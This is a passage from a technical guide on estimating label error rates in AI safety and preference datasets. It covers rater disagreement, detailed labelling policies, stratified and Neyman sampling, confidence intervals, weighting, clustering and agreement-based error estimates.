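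The opposing view is that people really do differ in what they judge harmful, and that a dataset should record the spread of their judgements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself") reserves "error" for labels with invalid causes, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and argues that other variation should be preserved. *EVADE* (2025) gives a practical counterpart, taken from VariErr NLI, in which raters explain their labels and a label counts as an error only if the rater's reason fails to support it. Several labels for one item can pass this test.

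DICES was an early attempt to apply this view to chatbot safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published it in 2023 and included the raters' demographic details. As Jafari and colleagues summarise the findings, raters disagreed substantially and demographic factors predicted the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues later used the policy models to study what divides the groups. Millennials tended to object when a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept the response. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had called safe, so a dataset that kept only the majority label would lose those objections. These differences are between group majorities and are weak evidence of how any one person would rate a conversation.

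Both views have weaknesses. A written policy decides which side's values the labels follow, but people still disagree about those values. The spread of raters' answers can reflect differences in values, but it also includes slips and answers from people with no opinion, and it changes with the people recruited. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework that can accommodate both views. It separates the difficulty of the item, the rater's bias, momentary noise and the fit between rater and item, and it can assume either one truth for everybody or one for each person. The paper also proposes a diagnostic for which assumption suits a given task.

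Whether to treat disagreement as error can differ from question to question within one dataset. DICES told raters to judge the chatbot's reply, so a rater who judged the user's message instead was wrong on either view. Whether a chatbot may change the subject was an open question, so the raters' answers to it are evidence about what people want.

### What to measure

The choice of view changes what an audit should estimate. Suppose the policy says that changing the subject is safe, but 40% of the public would call it unsafe. Three raters each label the same 100 conversations of this kind twice. Ana always says safe, Ben always says unsafe, and Cal randomly says unsafe 40% of the time.

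| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the policy | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Distance from the public's answers | 40 points | 60 points | 0 points |
| Labels changed on repeated items | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The middle row shows the gap between the share of a rater's labels that are "unsafe" and the public's 40%. With more than two possible labels, the usual measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps across all the possible labels. Cal changes a label when one answer is "unsafe" and the other is "safe", which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

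Cal matches the public's distribution of labels perfectly without reading anything, so that distribution can't be used to judge an individual rater. It is better for judging a panel or a model that predicts how people will split. Ben is perfectly consistent but wrong on every item under the policy. An audit that measured only one of match to the public, consistency, or accuracy under the policy would therefore pick a different best rater depending on the measure.

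These three measures also need different data. Measuring error against the policy requires a reference label for each sampled item, while measuring inconsistency requires repeat labels but no reference. Measuring distance from the public requires many raters per item, drawn from that public. If 40% of the public would choose a given label, an estimate of that share from ten raters has a standard error of about 15 points. With 123 raters, as in DICES, it is about 4 points. Three raters per item are too few to estimate precisely how the public splits on any single item.

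### Writing a more detailed policy

A team that wants a single correct label can try to remove ambiguity by writing more rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes this approach at Cisco for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Each category has its own "constitution" with required elements, exclusions and worked examples, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It also has separate labels for the user's intent and the harmful material that appears, which a single safe/unsafe tag would not distinguish.

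Six language models classified real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the constitution. The rates are weighted to match how rarely harmful content occurs in ordinary traffic. On harassing intent, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 24.1 conversations per thousand with the paragraph and 1.0 with the constitution. GPT-5.4 Mini had the largest proportional reduction, from 22.9 to 0.4, or 57-fold.

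Part of this may come from the models flagging fewer conversations. If two models each flag one conversation in a thousand, they can disagree on at most two in a thousand, however badly they judge. The harassment constitution allows a flag only when every required element is unambiguously present, and in some cases Berlin and Swanda had as few as 16 positives. Agreement on the rare harmful conversations would be a harder test than agreement on all conversations.

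People didn't benefit as clearly. Four annotators read the full constitutions and labelled 392 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Berlin and Swanda compared three of the annotators with three language models given the same documents.

| Items without a unanimous label for intent, per 1,000 | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
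| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap is wide only for non-violent crime, and a single rule seems to account for most of it. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but in about 100 similar cases, such as a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four annotators didn't flag it. Under the written policy, the majority was wrong. Someone who treats the spread of labels as the truth would say the annotators had shown how most people regard piracy. The study had no group of people working from a short definition, so we can't tell from it whether the longer one improved human agreement.

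Even with more rules, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. In a sample checked by hand, most cases were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. The adjudicator could reach a verdict only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

Labels can also be wrong when raters agree on them. The first harassment constitution, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. Compared with the human labels on HarmBench, labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the rest. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, and all four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several models applying that document faithfully would probably have agreed on most of these cases, so checking their agreement wouldn't have exposed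 the problem. Later revisions reduced the miss rate to 48%.

Berlin and Swanda changed the document when the raters unanimously rejected the result it gave on defamation, but kept it when most of them rejected the result it gave on piracy. Both decisions are defensible, but neither follows from how many raters agreed. Whether the raters or the rule had been in error depended on what someone decided the policy should cover.

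## Which items should be relabelled, and how many?

Reference labels are the expensive part of measuring an error rate, so most teams relabel a sample and estimate the overall rate from it. What they can estimate depends on how they drew the sample. In this section's calculations, we assume the reference labels are correct.

### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. If a team relabels $n$ items and finds $k$ errors, it estimates the error rate as $\hat p = k/n$. The estimate has a standard error, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, of

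$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 20 errors in 400 items, the estimate is 5% and the standard error is 1.1 points.

The textbook 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 2.9% to 7.1% here. It works badly for small samples and for rates near zero. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true rate in samples of 20, averaging over all possible rates. The Wald interval did so only 85.1% of the time, and the Wilson interval 95.3%. With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

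$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4n}{n}}}{1 + z^2/n}.$$

For 20 errors in 400 items, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 3.3% to 7.6%. It extends further above the 5% estimate than below it because a true rate of 7% produces more variable samples than a true rate of 3%.

If the sample contains no errors, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the error rate is known exactly. The rule of three gives a better upper bound. With a true error rate of $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. A team that finds no errors in 300 items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds none in 50 items, it can only say that the rate is below 6%.

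Random sampling requires many labels when the thing being counted is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels are needed to estimate a share to within a given fraction of its true value, with 95% confidence.

| True share | Within 20% of it | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
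| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

Sensitivity has the same problem, because only the unsafe items in the sample can be used to estimate it. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 points takes about 320 unsafe items. If 1% of the data is unsafe, a team would have to label about 32,000 random items to find that many.

### Sampling within strata

Stratified sampling divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Let stratum $h$ hold $N_h$ of the $N$ items, so that its weight is $W_h = N_h/N$. If the team labels $n_h$ items there and a share $\hat p_h$ of them are unsafe, it estimates the overall share as

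$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h.$$

The variance of this estimate, the square of its standard error, is

$$\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 \approx p_h(1-p_h),$$

where $p_h$ is the true unsafe share in the stratum and $S_h$ is its standard deviation. The term in brackets corrects for sampling from a finite population, and it hardly matters when the team labels a small part of each stratum. Wei and colleagues square this term in their appendix, which is a slip, but the difference is negligible for samples like theirs.

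Stratifying helps most when each stratum is as uniform as possible. In the extreme case, described in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016), every item in a stratum has the same true answer, so one label is enough for the whole stratum. Strata where about half of the items are unsafe vary the most, so they need more labels for their size.

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division of a fixed budget of $n$ labels in 1934. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

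$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}.$$

Ignoring the finite-population term, the variance is then $\left(\sum_h W_h S_h\right)^2/n$, the smallest possible for those strata. The formula rarely gives whole numbers. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) show in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* that assigning labels one at a time, each to the stratum where it reduces the variance most, gives the best whole-number allocation.

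### One million conversations

Suppose a developer has one million conversations and a classifier that gives each a risk score. The developer uses the scores to divide the conversations into three strata. The classifier flags only the conversations in the first stratum as unsafe.

| Stratum | Conversations | Unsafe share | Unsafe conversations | Standard deviation | Neyman's share of 3,000 labels |
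|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 | 0.490 | 528 |
| Middle scores | 80,000 | 5% | 4,000 | 0.218 | 939 |
| Low scores | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 0.032 | 1,533 |

In all, 16,900 conversations are unsafe, a base rate of 1.69%. The classifier's precision is 60%, and its sensitivity is 12,000/16,900, or 71%. The developer doesn't know these figures and has to estimate them from the labels.

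Almost everything in the low-score stratum is safe, but it gets about half of the labels because it is 45 times the size of the flagged stratum. The next table compares four ways of allocating 3,000 labels.

| Design | Labels in each stratum | Standard error of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | left to chance | 0.24 points |
| Proportional to size | 60, 240, 2,700 | 0.18 points |
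| Equal | 1,000 each | 0.11 points |
| Neyman | 528, 939, 1,533 | 0.10 points |

A simple random sample would need about 16,000 labels to match the standard error of Neyman allocation. The estimated overall error rate of the classifier's labels has the same standard error as the estimated base rate, because an error is a safe item in the flagged stratum and an unsafe item elsewhere, and $p(1-p)$ is the same whichever you count.

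Equal allocation does well here only because the big stratum is so uniform. It did badly in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, which grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark by the model's stated confidence and repeatedly simulated an audit of 200 answers. Most answers fell into a few strata, and equal allocation put too many labels in the sparse ones. Its typical error was 4.56 points, against 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation. By the formula for a simple random sample, ignoring the strata would have given about 2.8, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying.

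### When the sample contains one or two missed harms

Sensitivity is harder to estimate than the base rate because the developer also has to know how many unsafe conversations the classifier passed, and 900 of these are among the 900,000 with low scores. By labelling 1,533 of the 900,000, the developer will find 1.5 of the 900 on average. Each one found counts as 900,000/1,533, or 587, unsafe conversations in the estimate. The table shows the sensitivity estimate for each possible number found, assuming that the samples from the other two strata match the true shares.

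| Unsafe items found among the 1,533 | Chance | Estimated number in the stratum | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 | 75.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 587 | 72.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 1,174 | 69.9% |
| 3 | 13% | 1,761 | 67.6% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 2,348 or more | 65.4% or less |

The correct sensitivity, 71%, isn't in the table because no whole number of unsafe conversations found in the sample produces it. In 22% of samples the developer finds none, and the point estimate then implies that none of the 900,000 conversations are unsafe. By the rule of three, they could contain up to about 1,760 unsafe conversations, which would put sensitivity at 67.6%.

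A standard error calculated from the sample also misses this. If the sample finds no unsafe items in a stratum, the usual formula gives that stratum a variance of zero, as if its share were known exactly. In the 22% case, the normal approximation gives an interval for sensitivity of about 70% to 80%. Webber's recommended method keeps the uncertainty:

1. For each stratum, with $r$ unsafe items among $n_h$ labels, draw a plausible unsafe share from a beta distribution with parameters $r + 0.5$ and $n_h - r + 0.5$. (Webber uses a closely related distribution that also allows for the finite size of the stratum.)
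2. Multiply each share by the size of its stratum and calculate the sensitivity.
3. Repeat this thousands of times (Webber used 40,000 draws) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

For the sample with no unsafe items from the large stratum, the interval is about 67% to 79%. The halves added in the first step allow for unsafe items that the sample missed. In Webber's simulations of legal document searches, where relevant documents are rare and scattered, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true sensitivity 86% of the time on average instead of the intended 95%. The recommended method reached 95%.

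Small samples also tend to overestimate the classifier's sensitivity. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true sensitivity is 25%. If reviewers check 100 of the 2,000 retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 not retrieved, the average estimate is 31%. In about 5% of samples, the reviewers find no relevant documents among those not retrieved, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a perverse incentive to check fewer items.

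With the Neyman allocation, the standard error of the developer's sensitivity estimate is 3.9 points, compared with 6.4 for a random sample of the same size. The allocation that minimises this standard error (241, 1,049 and 1,711) lowers it only to 3.8 points. Switching to it isn't worthwhile, because labelling fewer flagged conversations raises the standard error of precision from 2.1 to 3.2 points.

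Dividing the large stratum helps more. Suppose a second classifier could pick out 100,000 of the 900,000 conversations, and these included 800 of the 900 unsafe ones. Reallocating the budget over four strata would then raise the expected number of unsafe conversations found among the 900,000 from 1.5 to 4.8, and lower the chance of finding none from 22% to less than 1%. The standard error of sensitivity would fall to 3.1 percentage points.

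A second reviewer should check every "unsafe" reference label in the low-score stratum. If the first reviewers wrongly call 0.2% of safe conversations unsafe, they will produce about three false "unsafe" labels among the 1,533 conversations, twice as many as the correct ones. Without the second review, the developer would estimate the classifier's sensitivity at about 64%.

### Choosing the strata

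Items can first be sampled separately by their observed label. Relabelling a sample of the items labelled unsafe estimates the precision of the labels, and relabelling a sample of those labelled safe estimates the false-omission rate, the share of them that are really unsafe. Both estimates are needed to reconstruct the confusion matrix for the whole dataset.

Splitting each of those groups by a classifier's score usually brings the largest further gain, because the scores are easy to obtain and separate likely errors from unlikely ones. The classifier should differ from the labeller if possible, because a labeller's own score puts its confident mistakes in the stratum where errors seem least likely.

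Stratifying by topic ensures that the sample includes uncommon harms such as child exploitation, and lets you estimate a separate error rate for each topic. It improves the overall estimate only if topics differ in how often their labels are wrong. Stratifying by rater can reveal a rater whose labels are much worse than the others', but few teams can pay for enough labels to measure each rater precisely. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that stratifying saves the most human reviews when an AI judge predicts people's ratings well in some groups and badly in others.

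Combining all four can create too many strata, leaving each with too few labels to estimate its variability. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divided a dataset with four task groups into ten score bins per group. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of the 40 strata received only two labels each, and using five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate.

A bad classifier doesn't bias the estimate. The classifier only affects which items people label, and the estimate uses their labels to determine what is unsafe. Within each stratum the sample is random, so $\hat p_h$ is right on average, and the developer knows the weights $W_h$ exactly from counting the items in each stratum. The weighted sum is therefore right on average however the strata were formed.

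Uninformative risk scores can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the scores in the million conversations were pure noise, so that every stratum was 1.69% unsafe. Proportional allocation would then be as precise as a random sample. But the allocation of 528, 939 and 1,533, which labels the small strata heavily, would give a standard error of 0.30 points, compared with 0.24 for a random sample.

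Liu and colleagues used a judge's confidence to decide which strata needed more labels when estimating the share of answers that the cited evidence supported. They tested this on real data from 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top stratum, so that stratum's quota fell from 25 labels to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme worsened the results in 26 of 27 configurations.

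Proportional allocation within score strata, which they recommend starting with, is sound for common outcomes but loses a lot of precision for rare harms. In the million conversations, its standard error is 0.18 points, compared with 0.10 for Neyman allocation.

### Pilot samples

Neyman's formula uses the standard deviation of each stratum, which depends on the share that the team is trying to measure. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that in practice teams have to learn the standard deviations from the same samples they use for the estimate. The usual solution is a pilot, in which the team labels a few items in every stratum, estimates the standard deviations, and uses them to allocate the rest of the budget.

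Kumar and Raj describe a trade-off in choosing the pilot's size. A small pilot gives poor estimates of the standard deviations and so a poor allocation, while a large one spends most of the budget equally across strata, leaving little to allocate based on what the pilot found.

Small pilots are risky when harms are rare. Suppose the developer labels 50 conversations in each of the three strata. There is a 95% chance that the 50 low-scoring conversations include no unsafe ones. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum is then zero, so it gets no more labels under Neyman's formula. The true standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, larger than with a random sample of 3,000, but the standard error calculated from the labels would be about 0.05 points.

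Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary unsafe item and one imaginary safe item to each stratum's pilot. The low-score stratum then appears to be 1/52, or 1.9%, unsafe. This is far too high, so the stratum gets more labels than it needs. With typical pilot results in the other two strata, the allocation is about 190, 410 and 2,400. The standard error is 0.13 points, close to the ideal 0.10.

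Yu and colleagues propose updating the allocation after every label. Their algorithm adds a margin to each stratum's estimated variance, and the margin shrinks as the stratum receives more labels. The algorithm therefore favours strata with few labels until it has enough data to estimate their variance well.

Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can bias it. If a stratum's pilot happens to contain no unsafe items, the stratum gets few further labels, so its estimate stays too low. A stratum whose pilot happens to contain too many unsafe items gets more labels, which correct its estimate. When Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot labels with the later ones for their 19 systems, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Using the pilot only to set the allocation and estimating the rate from new labels avoids this bias, but discards the pilot labels.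 Setting a generous minimum number of labels for every stratum limits the bias without discarding them.

### The keyword filter on CivilComments

The study by Wei and colleagues is a good test of these methods on moderation data because they already had labels for every item and could compare each design's estimates with the true values. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation, but Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and sensitivity instead.

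The study used CivilComments, which contains about 1.7 million comments from news sites. At least ten annotators had judged each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them said it was. By that standard, 5.9% of the comments were toxic. To simulate a platform's filter, the study removed every comment containing any of ten words that a simple model associated with toxicity.

The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

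Measuring the 33% sensitivity requires estimating the share of unfiltered comments that are toxic, which was 4.1%. Wei and colleagues call this share the false-negative rate, but it is a false-omission rate. They aimed to estimate it to within 20% of its value, which would place sensitivity between 28.9% and 37.9%. A random sample would need about 2,250 labels to reach that precision.

To form the strata, they trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 11,000 other comments, half of them toxic, and sorted the unfiltered comments by its score. They then varied the number of bins, how they cut them and how they allocated labels among them. The worst designs were no better than random sampling, while the best needed up to half as many labels.

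They recommend quantile bins, which hold equal numbers of comments, over bins that cover equal ranges of the score. Most comments score near zero, so equal ranges put nearly all of them in one bin. They also recommend using a pilot to decide how many labels each bin gets, which worked better than giving every bin the same number. With many bins, the pilot became wasteful because every bin needed its own labels. When toxic comments were rarer, larger pilots helped but extra bins didn't.

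They then applied the method to Reddit, looking for personal attacks in six communities with eight quantile bins and a pilot of 50 labels per bin. The classifier was trained on a seventh community, so the text was unfamiliar. The estimated saving over random sampling ranged from 15% to 42%. For the legal-advice community, where only 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, reaching the 20% target would still take about 5,000 labels.

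### Weighting an unequal sample

Analysing a stratified sample as if it were a random one gives wrong estimates. In the worked case, about 365 of the 3,000 labelled conversations are unsafe, or 12%, while the true base rate is 1.69%. Without weighting, the classifier's estimated sensitivity would also be wrong, at 317/365, or 87%, instead of 71%.

The correction is to weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged conversation in the sample represents 38 conversations, one with a middle score represents 85, and one with a low score represents 587. If item $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of selection and $y_i$ is 1 when it is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, the weighted estimate is

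$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

For a stratified sample, this is the same as the estimator above. It also works when every item has its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest has run every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times a risk score from a safety model. Depending on the policy, the share of violating items in this sample was 6 to 11 times the share in a sample weighted by views alone.

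Two safeguards protect the estimate from bias. First, every item has some chance of selection, because the formula adds a small constant to the risk score and gives unscored items a typical score. Second, the risk score is never used as a label. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score progressively worse at separating violations from other content. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while its interval widened by 27% and then by 63%.

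Weighting can't correct a sample that deliberately excluded some items, because an item with no chance of being selected has no weight. The hard prompts that Ferrao and colleagues relabelled are such a sample.

Very unequal weights are risky because a few items can dominate the estimate. A common check is Kish's effective sample size, $\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2/\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of item $i$. For the 3,000 conversations it is 1,866, which is the number of random labels the sample would be worth if the risk scores were pure noise. The earlier figure of 16,000 is higher because it accounts for the information in the risk scores.

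In simulations at Pinterest, sampling by views multiplied by the risk score narrowed the interval by 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15% but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the labels. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

### Why flagged items are not enough

Many teams routinely review only the flagged items, which adds little work because those items have to go to a human anyway. This gives a good estimate of precision, but it can't give an overall error rate, because every miss is among the items that nobody reviewed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, after studies in which only patients with a positive test result went on to the definitive examination.

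*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a way to calculate the range of error rates consistent with such a review. The unreviewed items could all be safe or all be unsafe, so the true rate lies between the rates calculated under those two assumptions. Suppose the developer reviews all 20,000 flagged conversations and finds 8,000 false alarms. The classifier's overall error rate is then between 0.8% and 98.8%, and its sensitivity is between 1.2% and 100%. The true values in this example are 1.29% and 71%. Further review of the flagged items would not narrow those ranges, but reviewing a modest random sample of the other 980,000 conversations would.

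Sometimes the unflagged items don't exist. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are designed to collect audio only after they detect their wake word, so nobody can later count the times they failed to respond. Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues (2022), in *AB/BA analysis*, show that one can still compare two detectors. Each runs on the devices of a random group of users, and engineers then run each detector on the recordings that the other one collected. By Bayes' theorem,

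$$\frac{\text{sensitivity of B}}{\text{sensitivity of A}} = \frac{P(\text{B detects} \mid \text{A detected, wake word present})}{P(\text{A detects} \mid \text{B detected, wake word present})}.$$

If B picks up 90% of A's true detections and A picks up 80% of B's, B's sensitivity is 1.125 times A's. The ratio is the same whether B and A caught 90% and 80% of all wake words or 9% and 8%.

The method would suit a company that, for privacy reasons, keeps only the conversations that its safety filter flags. Testing a new filter on data that an old one collected can understate the improvement. In one real deployment, the new detector's sensitivity was 3% higher than the old one's on Amazon's ordinary test set, which consisted of audio that current or older detectors had accepted. The two-way comparison, with about 7,000 labelled recordings per detector, gave an improvement of 16%, because the ordinary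 test set contained few of the recordings that only the new detector would have caught.

### Items that come in clusters

The formulas above assume that each sampled item is a separate piece of evidence. Ten messages from one conversation are not, because a labeller that misreads the conversation will probably get several of them wrong. Suppose a sample has $n$ labels in clusters of $m$, and the errors of any two items in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. Adding up the variances and covariances within each cluster gives

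$$\text{variance of } \hat p = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. For a sample of 3,000 messages, ten from each of 300 conversations, with a correlation of 0.3 within conversations, it is 3.7. The sample gives about as much precision as 810 independent messages, and a team that ignored the clustering would report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

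The loss of precision from clustering depends on the number of sampled items per cluster, not the cluster's full size. Taking one message from each of 3,000 conversations avoids the problem of correlated errors within a conversation. If a reviewer has to read the whole conversation anyway, labelling all its messages may still be worthwhile, but the standard error should then be calculated by treating conversations, not messages, as the independent units. One simple method is to resample the same number of conversations with replacement many times, recalculate the error rate each time, and use the standard deviation of those rates as the standard error.

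Labels from the same rater also form a cluster. Suppose a dataset has thousands of raters and a team audits 50 labels from each of 20 raters. Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors by the same rater gives a design effect of 3.45, so the 1,000 labels are as informative as about 290 independent ones. Auditing five labels from each of 200 raters would be as informative as about 830. If the dataset has only 20 raters and the sample includes all of them, the raters are strata instead of clusters, and the design effect from clustering disappears. The audit then measures the error rate of those 20 raters and provides little information about raters hired later.

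Reviewers can cause a similar problem. If one strict reviewer supplies all 3,000 reference labels, their strictness affects every label, and a larger sample won't average it out. Randomly assigning items to several reviewers, with some items going to two of them, at least makes the effect visible.

### Sampling preference pairs

For preference labels, the target is the flip rate, and everything above applies with "flipped" in place of "unsafe". The natural score for making strata is the reward gap, which is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. A large positive gap supports the label, a gap near zero means the two responses score about the same, and a large negative gap suggests that the label is flipped.

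Consider 100,000 pairs with the following invented flip rates and a budget of 1,000 reference comparisons.

| Reward gap | Pairs | Flip rate | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | 60,000 | 3% | 348 |
| Near zero | 30,000 | 35% | 486 |
| Clearly negative | 10,000 | 60% | 166 |

The overall flip rate is 18.3%. The standard error is 1.22 points for a random sample, 1.05 with proportional allocation and 0.93 with Neyman allocation. The Neyman sample is as precise as a random sample of about 1,700 comparisons. This gain is much smaller than for the million conversations because flips are common, so even a random sample contains many of them. For preference data, proportional allocation is only slightly less precise than Neyman allocation.

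The closest real evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot responses: AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3. They estimated how often people preferred a designated response, not how often a label was wrong, but the sampling problem is similar. Two AI judges scored every pair in both orders to reduce position bias, and the researchers divided the pairs into ten bins by score. With a quarter of the pairs labelled, sampling without the bins raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%, depending on the dataset and judge. Shifting labels towards the bins where the judge was unsure changed the error by between −7% and +4%. Adjusting the final estimate with the scores as well would have cut the error by at most 3.5%, even with the best possible adjustment.

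The reward model should not have been trained on the labels under audit. If it was, some of the worst errors will have moved into the stratum with clearly positive gaps. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the strata would be less uniform and the interval wider.

If reviewers can answer "no clear difference", most of these answers will come from pairs with a gap near zero. The flip rate on the remaining pairs is then the weighted estimate of flipped pairs divided by the weighted estimate of clear pairs. Averaging the ratios from each stratum would give pairs with a gap near zero too much weight, because few of them count as clear.

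Comparisons that share a prompt form a cluster, because a rater who misunderstands the prompt may label all of them wrongly. PKU-SafeRLHF has nearly four preference labels per prompt. Clustering hardly matters in a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, since only about eight pairs of them would share a prompt. It would matter if the team sampled 250 prompts and relabelled every comparison under them.

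## What do repeated labels reveal when there is no reference?

Every sampling design so far needs reviewers whose labels the team trusts. A team without them may still have several labels for each item, from different raters or from one rater asked twice. Under certain assumptions, the team can use the pattern of agreement among those labels to estimate how often the raters are wrong. The most important assumption, that raters make mistakes independently, often fails.

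### From agreement to error

The earlier formula for how often a rater and a fallible reference disagree also applies to two raters who label items safe or unsafe. If each is wrong with probability $e$ and their mistakes are independent, their agreement rate is

$$a = 1 - 2e(1-e),$$

and solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The equation has another solution, $1-e$, which describes raters who are usually wrong, so the formula is valid only if the raters do better than chance. The same formula works for preference labels, with $e$ as the flip rate.

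*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that the company's researchers and its crowd workers chose the same response in only about 63% of about 320 comparisons from its test data. That implies an error rate of 24.5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 58% to 68%, and the implied error rate from 30% down to 20%.

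OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how often its training labellers, screened with a test, agreed with one another. It gives a separate figure for held-out labellers, who produced none of the training data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives figures comparing crowd workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately with workers who gave one overall preference.

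| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 24.5% |
| OpenAI's training labellers | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI's held-out labellers | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.65% | 25.9% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 19.2% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.53% | 21.3% |

Anthropic's 63% comes from a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The full dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness ones, so about two thirds of the 320 were probably about helpfulness. The researchers also suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their preference model, trained to predict the workers' choices, was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

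The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful here too. Anthropic's researchers had designed the task, while the workers largely used their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The company had picked the workers for the quality of their writing, not the accuracy of their labels. If the two groups have different error rates, $e_1$ and $e_2$, the relation becomes

$$2a - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

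An agreement of 63% then fits workers who are wrong 37% of the time and researchers who are never wrong, or workers who are wrong 34% of the time and researchers who are wrong 10% of the time. The average of the two error rates can be at most 24.5%, which happens when both groups are wrong equally often.

There is slight evidence that the workers were the less accurate group. The largest preference model was trained on the workers' labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. If mistakes are independent, the model must have made fewer errors than the workers, whatever the researchers' error rate was. This could happen if training averaged out many of the workers' individual mistakes.

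The formula also underestimates the error rate when some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the pairs are easy and half are close, and each rater is wrong on 5% of the easy pairs and 45% of the close ones. Their average error rate is 25%. They agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 50.5% of the close ones, or 70.5% overall, and from this the formula estimates an error rate of 18%.

### Kappa

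Raters who detect nothing can still agree most of the time. If two people each flag a random 5% of items, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Two raters with the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier example agree on 90.1% when 5% of items are unsafe, slightly less than the pair who flag at random.

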